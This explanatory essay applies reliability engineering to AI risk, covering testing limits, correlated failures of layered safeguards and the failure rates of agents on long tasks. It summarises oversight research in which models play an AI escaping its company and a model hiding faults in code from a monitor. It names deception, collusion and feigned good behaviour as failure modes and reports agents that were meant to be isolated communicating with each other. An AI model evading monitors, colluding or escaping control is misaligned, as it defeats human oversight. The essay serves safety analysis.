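The same arithmetic explains why reactor engineers turned to fault trees. They would need 60,000 reactor-years without a meltdown to show that the rate is below 1 in 20,000 per year. Frank von Hippel, one of the Lewis reviewers, added a footnote doubting that fault trees could give high confidence in a rate well below the limit that experience had set.

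Software engineers reached the same limit in the 1990s. Aviation standards can require catastrophic failures to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours. Testing that claim would take three billion hours, or about 340 years with a thousand copies running continuously. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded that tests could not feasibly establish such reliability. They also argued that running several separately written programs would not help, because engineers would have to assume that the programs fail independently, which tests could not establish either.

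A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only about an even chance of surviving another 1,000 if its testers started with no strong view about the failure rate (Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, 1993).

Testing therefore cannot provide most of the confidence that critical systems need. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, say that this confidence requires a near-complete understanding of how the critical components behave. They consider such an understanding infeasible for AI and would rather trust simpler components that guard the AI.

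AI developers have one advantage over reactor engineers because they can afford to run three million test conversations. But if those conversations are variations on a few hundred prompts, they are not independent trials. Even at a failure rate of one in a million, a service that handled a billion conversations a day would produce a thousand failures daily. It is also hard to say what would count as a trial for the loss of human control.

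### The Compton constant

In May 2025 Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for safe AI, called on AI companies to calculate the probability of losing control of superintelligence. He cited the precedent of physicists who, before the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test of 1945, considered whether the bomb might ignite the atmosphere. According to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), Tegmark had done a similar calculation for highly advanced AI and found a 90 per cent probability that it would pose an existential threat.

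Tegmark and three MIT colleagues had named this probability of losing control the "Compton constant", after Arthur Compton, a leading physicist on the atomic bomb project. Their paper, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), studies whether weaker AI models can supervise stronger ones. The researchers had language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini". In Mafia, villagers look for a secret killer among them. In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a fault in a program and another inspects it. In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a company, another plays its monitor, and a third narrates what happens.

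The researchers rate the players on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If the Houdini's rating at a game is d points above the Guard's, then:

chance that the Guard wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(d/400))

Players with equal ratings each win half the time, and a Guard rated 400 points lower than its opponent wins about 9 per cent of the time. The researchers then compare these ratings with the models' general ability, measured by a public leaderboard, and fit lines to estimate what happens as the gap in general ability grows.

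Supervision can also proceed in steps, with each model that passes inspection guarding the next. Suppose Guards have a 200-point advantage over Houdinis of equal general ability, and the model that needs supervising is 500 points more able than the first Guard. In a single step, the Guard is 300 points behind and wins 15 per cent of the time. Adding a model halfway between them creates two contests, and in each the Guard is 50 points behind and has a 43 per cent chance of winning. The Guards must win both, so the overall chance is 0.43 × 0.43, or about 18 per cent. A third step would lower it to 16 per cent.

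Engels and colleagues estimate that, with a gap of 400 points in general ability and the best number of steps, supervision succeeds 51.7 per cent of the time in Debate, 13.5 per cent in Mafia, 10.0 per cent in Backdoor Code and 9.4 per cent in Wargames. The Debate figure is close to the 50 per cent a judge would score by tossing a coin.

These estimates assume that the fitted lines stay straight and that success at one step is independent of success at the next. The researchers also had to instruct the models to misbehave, and they note that role-playing an escape is very different from escaping. In Wargames, more capable models were hardly any better at escaping. That would be surprising in real escapes, and is probably due more to how the game works.

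Tegmark's 90 per cent is close to the failure rates in Backdoor Code and Wargames, but those rates describe two games at one gap in ability. The paper claims only that the method would estimate the Compton constant once researchers had applied it in more realistic settings.

### What the Los Alamos physicists calculated

It is unclear what number Compton himself gave. Engels and colleagues, who call the story apocryphal, report an estimate below 3 in 100,000. Philip Ball gives 3 in a million in *Nautilus*, and *The Guardian* gives one in three million. The largest of these figures is 90 times the smallest. Ball and *The Guardian* both rely on an interview with Compton that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959. Ball wonders how much of the interview took place, since many quotations repeat Compton's memoir almost word for word.

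The surviving calculation is in LA-602, a 1946 report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller that Los Alamos National Laboratory has since released. The physicists calculated a physical safety margin by comparing the energy that very hot air would gain as nitrogen nuclei fused with the energy it would lose as radiation. If the losses are greater, the reaction dies out. They called the ratio of losses to gains the "safety factor". Its lowest value is about 1.6, according to the abstract quoted in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*

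The physicists deliberately overestimated the danger. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react together, so they based the rate on the full size of the nuclei, and they chose the most dangerous assumption about the energy released. Even then, the ratio fell to 1.6 only at temperatures of many tens of billions of degrees, far hotter than any bomb they were considering would get, as the historian Alex Wellerstein explains in a comment published in Horgan (2023), *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*.

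Nobody can convert a safety factor of 1.6 into a probability without also estimating how likely the physicists were to be wrong. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos and had examined the problem in 1942, rejected the idea of odds. Nautilus quotes him as saying, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

The report itself was less certain, allowing for the "distant possibility" that the air could burn in some other way. It called for more work because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares this ending with OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which said that the model was probably not yet able to replicate itself and also called for further research. He writes as though the physicists' report came before the Trinity test, but it came a year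 after.

Because the physicists had written down a mechanism, others could check it. According to Wellerstein, whose account Horgan includes, another group repeated the work in 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, and reached essentially the same conclusion. In the 1970s, scientists at the Livermore laboratory calculated that igniting the oceans would take twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and a bomb far larger than anyone could build.

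Nobody has identified a comparable mechanism for losing control of AI, or a ratio that would have to fall below 1 before that could happen. A Guard's win rate is a frequency observed in a game, and no physical law determines how it will change as models get stronger. The Los Alamos precedent therefore supports requiring a company to show that its system could not escape even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about the system's abilities. This demand differs from Tegmark's because it is much closer to a deterministic guarantee than to a percentage.

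### How far rough numbers help

The best defence of rough numbers is that people judge these risks anyway, and a number makes their judgements easier to examine. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* argues that estimates let decision-makers compare scenarios and see where AI adds most to a danger, and that they make experts state how unsure they are. It also warns that people tend to give too much weight to figures that look precise.

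The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept a risk of human extinction from AI of up to 2 per cent. Häggström points out that if companies applied this limit to each new model, a few dozen releases would make extinction more likely than survival. If the risks are independent, it takes 35 releases. The problem is clear without data, because the 2 per cent is the risk Aaronson would accept, not an estimate of the actual risk. Anyone who proposes a limit has to say whether it applies to each release or to all of them together.

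Underestimating every failure rate by the same factor can still change how risks rank. Suppose every component in the chemical plant fails three times as often as the engineers thought. The chance that both pumps fail rises ninefold, from 0.0004 to 0.0036, while the chance that the shared valve sticks only triples, from 0.001 to 0.003. A third pump is now a better purchase than a more reliable valve. The engineers could discover their error from maintenance records. AI assessors have few such records, so they should try a wide range of values and trust a ranking only if it holds across that range.

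Total probabilities are the hardest to defend, partly because readers remember the figure and forget the uncertainty. Lewis and colleagues criticised the Executive Summary of WASH-1400, its most widely read part, for not emphasising the uncertainties enough. In response, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew any past endorsement of the summary.

Lewis and colleagues recommended that analysts who lack data still draw the trees, because these show how accidents could unfold. The analysts should state the limits of their knowledge and not be pressured to quantify what can't be quantified. An AI developer could do this today by publishing a tree of the ways its model might help an attacker, with test results on the branches it has tested and the rest left blank.

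## Multiplying the failure rates of several safeguards

To prevent misuse of its model, a company can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter both what users type and what the model writes, and have a second model watch the conversation. This approach is called defence in depth, and harm occurs only if all the safeguards fail. The psychologist James Reason pictured such safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese. The holes in a slice are the conditions in which that safeguard fails, and an accident happens only where the holes in all the slices line up.

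If safeguards fail independently, the probability that they all fail together is the product of their failure rates. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. Multiplying the ten rates gives a joint failure rate of one in ten billion, far better than a single safeguard that fails one time in a hundred. But if the ten always fail on the same occasions, the joint rate is one in ten, the same as for one of them alone.

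Testing could hardly confirm the smaller figure, because it would take about 30 billion trials without a joint failure. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli find the other arguments for assuming that separately written programs fail independently too weak for engineers to rely on.

### When a tenth of the failures have a shared cause

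Most real safeguards fall somewhere between the two extremes. Reliability engineers handle the middle ground with the beta-factor model, which splits each safeguard's failures into two parts. A fraction β comes from a shared cause that disables every safeguard at once (a common-cause failure), and the rest are independent. For n safeguards that each fail with probability p:

chance that all fail ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)^n

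If a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from the shared cause, ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten will all fail together about one time in a hundred (0.1 × 0.1 + (0.09)^10). That is 100 million times the rate for independent safeguards, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause.

| Number of safeguards | Independent | A tenth of failures shared | Perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
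| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.018 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.0000000001 | 0.010 | 0.1 |

After the third safeguard, adding more of the same kind barely lowers the joint failure rate. Halving β would halve that rate for all ten safeguards, so the money is better spent on finding the shared cause.

In the chemical plant with two emergency pumps, the drawings showed the shared valve, and maintenance records showed how often it stuck. Without such records, someone has to guess β, the shared fraction. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) apply the model from an industrial safety standard to three AI models that vote on an answer. They had no measured value for β, so they tried five values between 0 and 1.

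### Twenty-seven programs for one task

By the 1980s, engineers were applying the multiplication argument to software. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and a computer runs them all and uses the majority answer. If the programs fail independently, most of them will almost never be wrong at the same time. The Airbus A310 already used two separately written programs to control its wing flaps, and disconnected the system if they disagreed.

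John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave students at two American universities the specification for part of an anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 tests before it was accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 accepted programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

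Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, and six of those never failed. If the programs had failed independently, at their individual failure rates, two or more would have failed on the same input about 127 times. This actually happened 1,255 times, including two inputs on which eight programs failed together.

Students at both universities made the same mistakes. For example, four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers.

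Programs written by people who never communicate can still fail together, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 2 per cent of inputs are hard, and two programs each fail on half of these and on nothing else. Each program then fails on 1 per cent of all inputs, so if their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.01 per cent. But even if chance alone decides which hard inputs each program gets wrong, both will fail on a quarter of the hard inputs, or 0.5 per cent of all inputs, which is 50 times the predicted rate.

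Knight and Leveson had tested one small application, and they concluded only that N-version programming might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless. Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately.

### Defence in depth in AI safety

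Dung and Mai report that OpenAI lists defence in depth among its core safety principles and that Google DeepMind appeals to it in its plans for preventing misuse. They also cite Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models and argues that such research is best seen as one layer of defence among several.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) borrows the formula as well as the term. It criticises the lack of estimates of how much each layer contributes, and proposes multiplying the rates at which the layers miss attacks, with a correction for when the layers' failures are not independent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for keeping AI agents within the law, uses the same product but warns that correlated failures reduce the benefit, so it spreads its safeguards across different mechanisms, models and organisations. That is sensible, though somebody still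 has to measure how much independence the separation achieves.

Dung and Mai approached the question by looking for shared weaknesses. They took seven techniques for making AI systems behave as people intend and asked which of seven failure modes could defeat each one:

| Technique | How it works | Failure modes that apply |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favours the better ones | 5 |
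| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | Another model rates the answers against written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
| Debate | Two models argue and a person picks the winner | 5, with 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and adjust the internal patterns behind concepts such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | Developers build a system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals | 1, with 2 unclear |
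| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, whose combined work trains a stronger one | 2 |

The failure modes are conditions in the world or in the models. Safety might cost more than developers will pay, or AI abilities might advance too far or too suddenly. Models might learn early on to feign good behaviour, or collude with one another. Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, might make a model misbehave much more widely. Judging work might be little easier than doing it. Good behaviour learned in training might not carry over to new situations.

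The first three techniques in the table are cheap and fit the way companies already train models, and they share five of the seven failure modes. Debate and representation engineering share only the last of the seven, so Dung and Mai recommend research on combining them. They also suggest that governments fund the expensive techniques, since companies in a race are unlikely to.

The analysis is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. A shared failure mode shows where two techniques might fail together, but the table gives no probabilities from which to calculate how often. Some of the judgements are unsettled within the paper. The table marks iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, while the text says it may be prone to both. A developer also couldn't simply combine all seven techniques, because some assume a different way of training from the one companies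 use. The analysis leaves out monitoring and safety testing, which developers can add to almost any model.

### Measuring how models fail together

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) provides some of the strongest evidence. It tested pairs of AI agents on retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction against a limit. The first agent handed its work to the second, and ordinary code, rather than another model, checked whether each had followed the rules.

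When both agents were copies of one Mistral model, the first failed on 39.4 per cent of 6,000 missions and the second on 37.2 per cent. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6 per cent of missions, but both failed on 36.3 per cent. At least one agent failed on 2,418 missions, and both failed on 2,177 of those (90.0 per cent).

The handoff may explain part of this, since a mistake by the first agent spoils what the second receives. But failures also coincided strongly in arrangements where the agents worked on the same mission without seeing each other's output. Developers also have to check that the agents are actually separated. In August 2026 the evaluation organisation METR found that supposedly isolated AI agents had been communicating with one another.

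Replacing the second agent with a different developer's model reduced the overlap from 90 to 79 per cent, but the two agents still failed together more than twice as often as they would if their failures were independent. Choosing a model from another developer had no consistent advantage over choosing a different model from the same developer. The experiment used only one replacement of each kind, and the replacements also differed in ability, so it doesn't show whether buying from several developers is worthwhile.

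Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared many more models, including 71 that answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions in one dataset. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with one third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often in these cases, even when they came from different developers. These figures don't show how often two models are wrong at once, because they cover only questions that both got wrong. They matter most where one model checks another, since a checker that has made the same mistake will mark the answer as correct.

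Forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini show a similar pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave the three models 568 questions about events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Some correlation is unavoidable, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. This also applies to people, yet Spiro cites typical correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

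### Why ten copies are worth 1.4 forecasters

Prediction markets also depend on errors cancelling out. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026), ten copies of a small Llama model bet on which of two answers to a question was true, and their errors had a correlation of 0.70.

Suppose N forecasters make errors with the same variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is:

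σ² × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) ÷ N

For M independent forecasters it would be σ² ÷ M. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent forecasters that the group is worth:

M = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With N = 10 and ρ = 0.70, this is 10 ÷ 7.3, or about 1.4. Adding more copies can never raise it above 1 ÷ 0.70, which is also about 1.4. The market results fit the formula. Markets of 5 to 40 copies were right 66.0 to 69.6 per cent of the time, compared with 70.2 per cent for a single copy.

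Mixing two families of models lowered the correlation to about 0.40, which makes ten forecasters equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Begin and colleagues attribute much of the problem to preference training, which trains a model to give answers people prefer. In one 8-billion-parameter model, this step raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. The questions test popular misconceptions, which many models may have learned from the same sources, so the correlations could be lower on other subjects.

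The 1.4 applies to averaged forecasts, and it would be a mistake to use it as the number of safeguards in a stack. If two safeguards each fail with probability p and their failures have correlation ρ, the chance that both fail is p² + ρp(1 − p). When each fails one time in ten and ρ is 0.70, that is 0.01 + 0.063, or 7.3 per cent, compared with 1 per cent if the failures were independent.

A majority vote among several models can fail to improve on the best one even when their errors are uncorrelated. Tunctürk and colleagues had three models read the official hazard statements for nine chemical substances, ten times each. On substances with more than one statement, the best model made no mistakes in 70 runs, while the other two failed on 7 of 69 and 30 of 70. A majority vote failed once in 70 runs, so it was more reliable than either weaker model but not clearly better than the best one. The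 two weaker models never failed together, but the test covered too few substances to show much about whether their errors are independent.

The one failed vote happened because a server error removed a model, leaving the other two to agree. The rule that combines the answers can also fail. Tunctürk and colleagues estimate that a vote that malfunctioned 5 per cent of the time would lose most of its advantage over the middle model.

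### Which way the error runs

When failures are positively correlated, a set of safeguards, only one of which has to work, fails more often than it would if failures were independent, while a chain of steps, all of which have to work, fails less often. The two Mistral agents show both effects. If only one agent had to succeed, a designer who assumed independence would have expected failure on 14.6 per cent of missions, but the true figure was 36.3 per cent. If both had to succeed, the designer would have expected success on 38.1 per cent, but the true figure was 59.7 per cent. The difference is 21.6 percentage points in both cases, because failures that coincide leave more missions on which neither agent fails.

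When the correlation is positive, multiplying success rates along a chain of agents therefore gives a cautious estimate, but multiplying the failure rates of safeguards gives an optimistic one. People use the second calculation to argue that a system is safe.

Bhardwaj and colleagues offer a certificate that puts a lower limit on the chance that every agent in a chain succeeds, without assuming anything about how failures are related. If the only evidence is each agent's own success rate, the limit for n agents is the sum of those rates minus (n − 1), or zero if that is negative. For four agents that each succeed 75 per cent of the time, the limit is 3 − 3 = 0, which is correct but uninformative, since no probability can be below zero. This worst case occurs when each agent fails on a different quarter of the missions, so that every mission goes wrong.

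Data on how often agents succeed together make the certificate more useful. The method calculates the lowest rate at which all the agents could succeed together, given the data and allowing for sampling error. In a test with four agents, all four succeeded on 53.3 per cent of 717 missions. The guaranteed minimum was 24.6 per cent using data on pairs of agents, and 41.2 per cent when data on groups of three were added. The guarantee holds only for the same mix of missions, arrangement of agents and model versions, so it no longer applies once a model is upgraded.

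Fitting a standard model of dependence looks easier, but such a model can overestimate reliability. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* recommends copulas for risks whose causes are unclear, and Bhardwaj and colleagues tested one on simulated data. They deliberately built a case in which the copula matched every pair of agents but overestimated how often three would succeed together. With 250 missions, its lower limit, which was meant to be cautious, exceeded the true reliability in 128 of 200 runs. With 2,000 missions, it did so in 198, because more data narrowed the margin of error around the wrong number. The beta-factor model could be similarly misleading if real safeguards don't share one cause that disables them all.

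For a stack of safeguards, the useful guarantee is an upper limit on the chance that all of them fail. Without data on how often the safeguards fail together, that limit is the failure rate of the most reliable one. For Dung and Mai's ten safeguards, the limit is one in ten.

### What still favours layers

The same limit also supports layering safeguards. If harm requires every safeguard to fail, adding another cannot make joint failure more likely unless it weakens the others, and it usually helps somewhat.

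In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment using programs written by AI. They tested 48 programs on a million inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of those inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. They then tested every possible group of three programs, using a majority vote to decide each group's output. Groups averaged 131 failures, compared with 387 for single programs.

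*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports a larger comparison, spanning twelve models, 224 programming problems and five languages. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that voting among five programs achieved less than half the gain in reliability that independence would have allowed. The smaller gain may still justify the extra versions when AI can write them cheaply, provided that nobody quotes the reliability figure for independent programs.

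Safeguards that work in different ways can come much closer to independence. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested safeguards that inspect an AI agent's proposed actions before it carries them out. One was a set of fixed rules that look for patterns in an action's text, and the others were AI models acting as judges. Of 560 actions that the safeguards should have blocked, the rules missed 13.4 per cent and one judge missed 10.5 per cent. Both missed the same 1.3 per cent, close to the 1.4 per cent that multiplication predicts. For two judges that each missed 10.5 per cent, multiplication predicts that both would miss 1.1 per cent, but both missed 5.2 per cent. In the beta-factor model, this corresponds to a β of nearly a half.

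But nobody was trying to get past these safeguards. Yang warns that the results describe one collection of actions and don't guarantee that the safeguards would stop an attacker who looks for actions that every layer misses. The rules also performed far worse on unfamiliar material, missing more than half of the actions they should have blocked in one of the three test sets. A developer could run the same comparison on its own safeguards, with skilled testers attacking all of them at once, and publish how often they all failed together.

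Testing each safeguard separately can't replace testing them together. When Yang added more rules, the number of misses by the rules alone fell by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed.

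## The constant failure rate and the half-life of AI agents

Unlike a filter that checks one message, an AI agent carries out a task by itself in many steps, so it has more chances to go wrong on longer tasks. In May 2025 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord proposed that agents fail at a constant rate, just as radioactive atoms decay at a constant rate, so each agent has a half-life. He gave up the idea nine months later, after someone fitted a more general formula to the same data.

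### Survival curves and hazard rates

Ord's formula comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last. It starts from the survival curve, S(t), which is the proportion of items still working at time t. If 900 of 1,000 light bulbs are still working after 600 hours and 500 are still working after 1,000 hours, then S(600) is 0.9 and S(1,000) is 0.5.

The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far. To estimate it, engineers divide the number of failures in a short period by the number of items still working when the period began. If 900 light bulbs are still working and 30 fail in the next 50 hours, the hazard is about 3 per cent per 50 hours. If 100 fail in the 50 hours after only 500 are left, the hazard has risen to 20 per cent, because the filaments are wearing out.

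When the hazard rate has a constant value λ, the same fraction of the survivors fails in every equal period, which gives exponential decay:

S(t) = e^(−λt)

Half the items have failed after ln 2 ÷ λ, the half-life. A quarter remain after two half-lives and an eighth after three. With a half-life of one hour, an item that is still working has about a 1.2 per cent chance of failing in each minute. An item that has lasted ten hours is as likely to survive the next hour as a new one.

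Engineers assume a constant failure rate for parts that fail mainly because of outside events, such as power surges, which destroy old and new electronics alike. The assumption saves a great deal of testing time, because running 1,000 units for 100 hours then provides as much information as running 100 units for 1,000 hours. It doesn't hold for parts that wear out, such as light bulbs, so testing 1,000 new bulbs for 100 hours each would reveal almost nothing about how likely a bulb is to fail in its thousandth hour.

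Early failures also rule out a constant failure rate. If some circuit boards in a batch have bad solder joints, the hazard is high at first and falls as those boards fail, which is why manufacturers often run new units for a while before selling them. Many products have both early failures and wear-out, with a long period of constant hazard in between, and engineers use the constant-rate formula only for that period.

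### What METR measured

The data came from METR, which evaluates AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on software tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model, they fitted a curve showing how its success rate fell as the time people needed for a task rose. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the human time at which its curve crosses 50 per cent. They found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

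The curve they fitted is a log-logistic one. If T is the 50 per cent horizon and b sets how steeply success falls, then:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ T)^b)

A one-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person about an hour, not to how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The tasks are tidier than most jobs, since each is self-contained and a program can score the result. METR found that agents do worse on messier work.

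Time horizons have since become too long for the task suite to measure reliably. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model could already do nearly every task in the suite. By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

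METR's next round of results appeared in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and puts the doubling time on the earlier plot at four months. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The half-life argument concerns the older suite and mostly shorter tasks.

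### Ord's proposal

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) suggests that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. The main reason given is that a long task consists of many smaller ones, and the agent has to get all of them right. If it has an 89 per cent chance of completing each ten-minute piece, and the pieces are independent, it completes a one-hour task about half the time (0.89^6). This would explain why an agent that can do one day's work may fail at two. If it has a 50 per cent chance of finishing Monday's work, and the same chance for Tuesday's, it has only a 25 per cent chance of finishing both.

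Under the formula, the 80 per cent horizon should be ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5, or 0.32, of the 50 per cent horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original study, the two horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Overall, exponential curves fitted METR's data about as well as log-logistic ones did, with one adjustable number instead of two.

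Ord also pointed out that the 50 and 80 per cent horizons had doubled at almost the same pace, every 212 and 213 days. This match is no evidence that the failure rate is constant. A rate that is constant within each task and halves every seven months as models improve would produce it, but as Ord noted, so would a curve of any other shape if the whole curve stretched as models improved.

If the failure rate is constant, the 99 per cent horizon is about a seventieth of the 50 per cent horizon, and it reaches any given length about four years after the 50 per cent horizon does. That forecast would be useful to a business that can't tolerate many mistakes.

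Ord said that the rate was only roughly constant, that other kinds of task might behave differently, and that somebody should compare the curves with proper statistics. He also noticed that the human results didn't fit a constant rate. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant rate would leave them with about 6 per cent at 12 hours, but they were still above 20 per cent. People may be better at correcting their own mistakes, but the human data also pooled people of different abilities, which can produce the same pattern. Some people also failed by giving up or running out of time, while the models failed only by submitting wrong answers, according to *Review Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a blog post about the METR study.

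### Hamilton's reanalysis

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, the usual next step in survival analysis after the exponential. It adds a shape parameter, k:

S(t) = 2^(−(t ÷ T)^k)

When k is 1, this is Ord's formula. When k is above 1, the hazard rises with time, as it does for light bulbs, and when k is below 1, it falls. With k at 0.6, the hazard drops by about a quarter every time t doubles.

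Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model. Ord's response of 4 February 2026, *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gives typical values of about 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for people. The models' k had barely changed as they improved, so the curve had stretched but kept nearly the same shape.

For an agent with a 50 per cent horizon of one hour, the formulas give these results. The log-logistic column uses b = 1, which makes the 80 per cent horizon a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon, close to the ratio METR measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

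| Human time for the task | Constant rate | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Log-logistic, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84% | 74% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 20% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 11% |
| Longest task with 99% success | 52 seconds | 3 seconds | 36 seconds |

Both errors from assuming a constant failure rate would make an agent look safer than it is. Suppose a developer argues that its agent is too unreliable to carry out a cyberattack that would take an expert eight hours. Under a constant rate, the agent succeeds once in 256 attempts, but under the Weibull curve it succeeds about once in 11. If the developer also sells the agent for routine work that must be right 99 per cent of the time, jobs can be up to 52 seconds long under the constant rate, but only 3 seconds under the Weibull curve.

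Ord accepted Hamilton's result because k was significantly below 1 for every model. The Weibull's better fit didn't persuade him, since a formula with an extra parameter always fits at least as well as the simpler formula it contains. METR's curve, read as a survival curve with b = 1, also implies a falling hazard, which has halved by the one-hour mark.

The reanalysis didn't settle which curve should replace the constant rate. METR's log-logistic curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull, but Ord slightly prefers the Weibull, only because he finds it more plausible in advance. He had been quite sure that Claude Opus 4.5 would have a more human-like k, because its 50 per cent horizon was excellent and its 80 per cent horizon only average. But its k was much like the other models', and he admitted he was puzzled.

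Few borrowed ideas in AI safety are corrected this clearly. Hamilton could test Ord's assumption by estimating one number, k, from public data, because Ord had stated it as an equation, said that he hadn't tested it properly, and described what a departure from it would look like. If Ord had written only that agents "decay" over long tasks, a k of 0.6 would not have contradicted him.

### Hazard over time, or differences between tasks

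Hamilton's result still depends on a condition that METR's data can't confirm. In a bulb test, someone notes the hour at which each bulb dies, but METR's data set doesn't show when a run went wrong. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the data set as recording, for each run, which AI attempted which task, how long the task takes a person, and whether the AI succeeded. To estimate the hazard between the first hour and the second, an analyst has to compare success on one-hour tasks with success on two-hour tasks. These are different tasks, so a gap in success rates may reflect differences other than length.

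The hazard can then appear to fall even when it is constant for every task. Suppose that half the tasks at every length are easy and half are hard. In each hour of human time, the agent has a 10 per cent chance of failing on an easy task and a 60 per cent chance of failing on a hard one, and neither figure changes.

| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Success on all tasks | Apparent hazard in the last hour |
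|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 40% | 65% | 35% |
| 2 hours | 81% | 16% | 48.5% | 25% |
| 3 hours | 73% | 6% | 40% | 18% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 3% | 34% | 14% |

The pooled hazard falls from 35 to 14 per cent, approaching 10 per cent, because by the fourth hour almost all of the agent's successes are on easy tasks. An analyst who saw only the last two columns could wrongly conclude that the agent becomes more reliable as it works.

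The statistician Frank Proschan explained this effect in *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate* (1963). He had records of how long the air-conditioning systems on a fleet of Boeing 720 airliners ran between failures. When he pooled the aircraft, the hazard fell with time, although a constant hazard described each aircraft reasonably well. He proved that pooling items with different constant hazards always produces a falling hazard. A k below 1 for the whole suite is therefore compatible with a constant rate on each task in it, a possibility Ord raised in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

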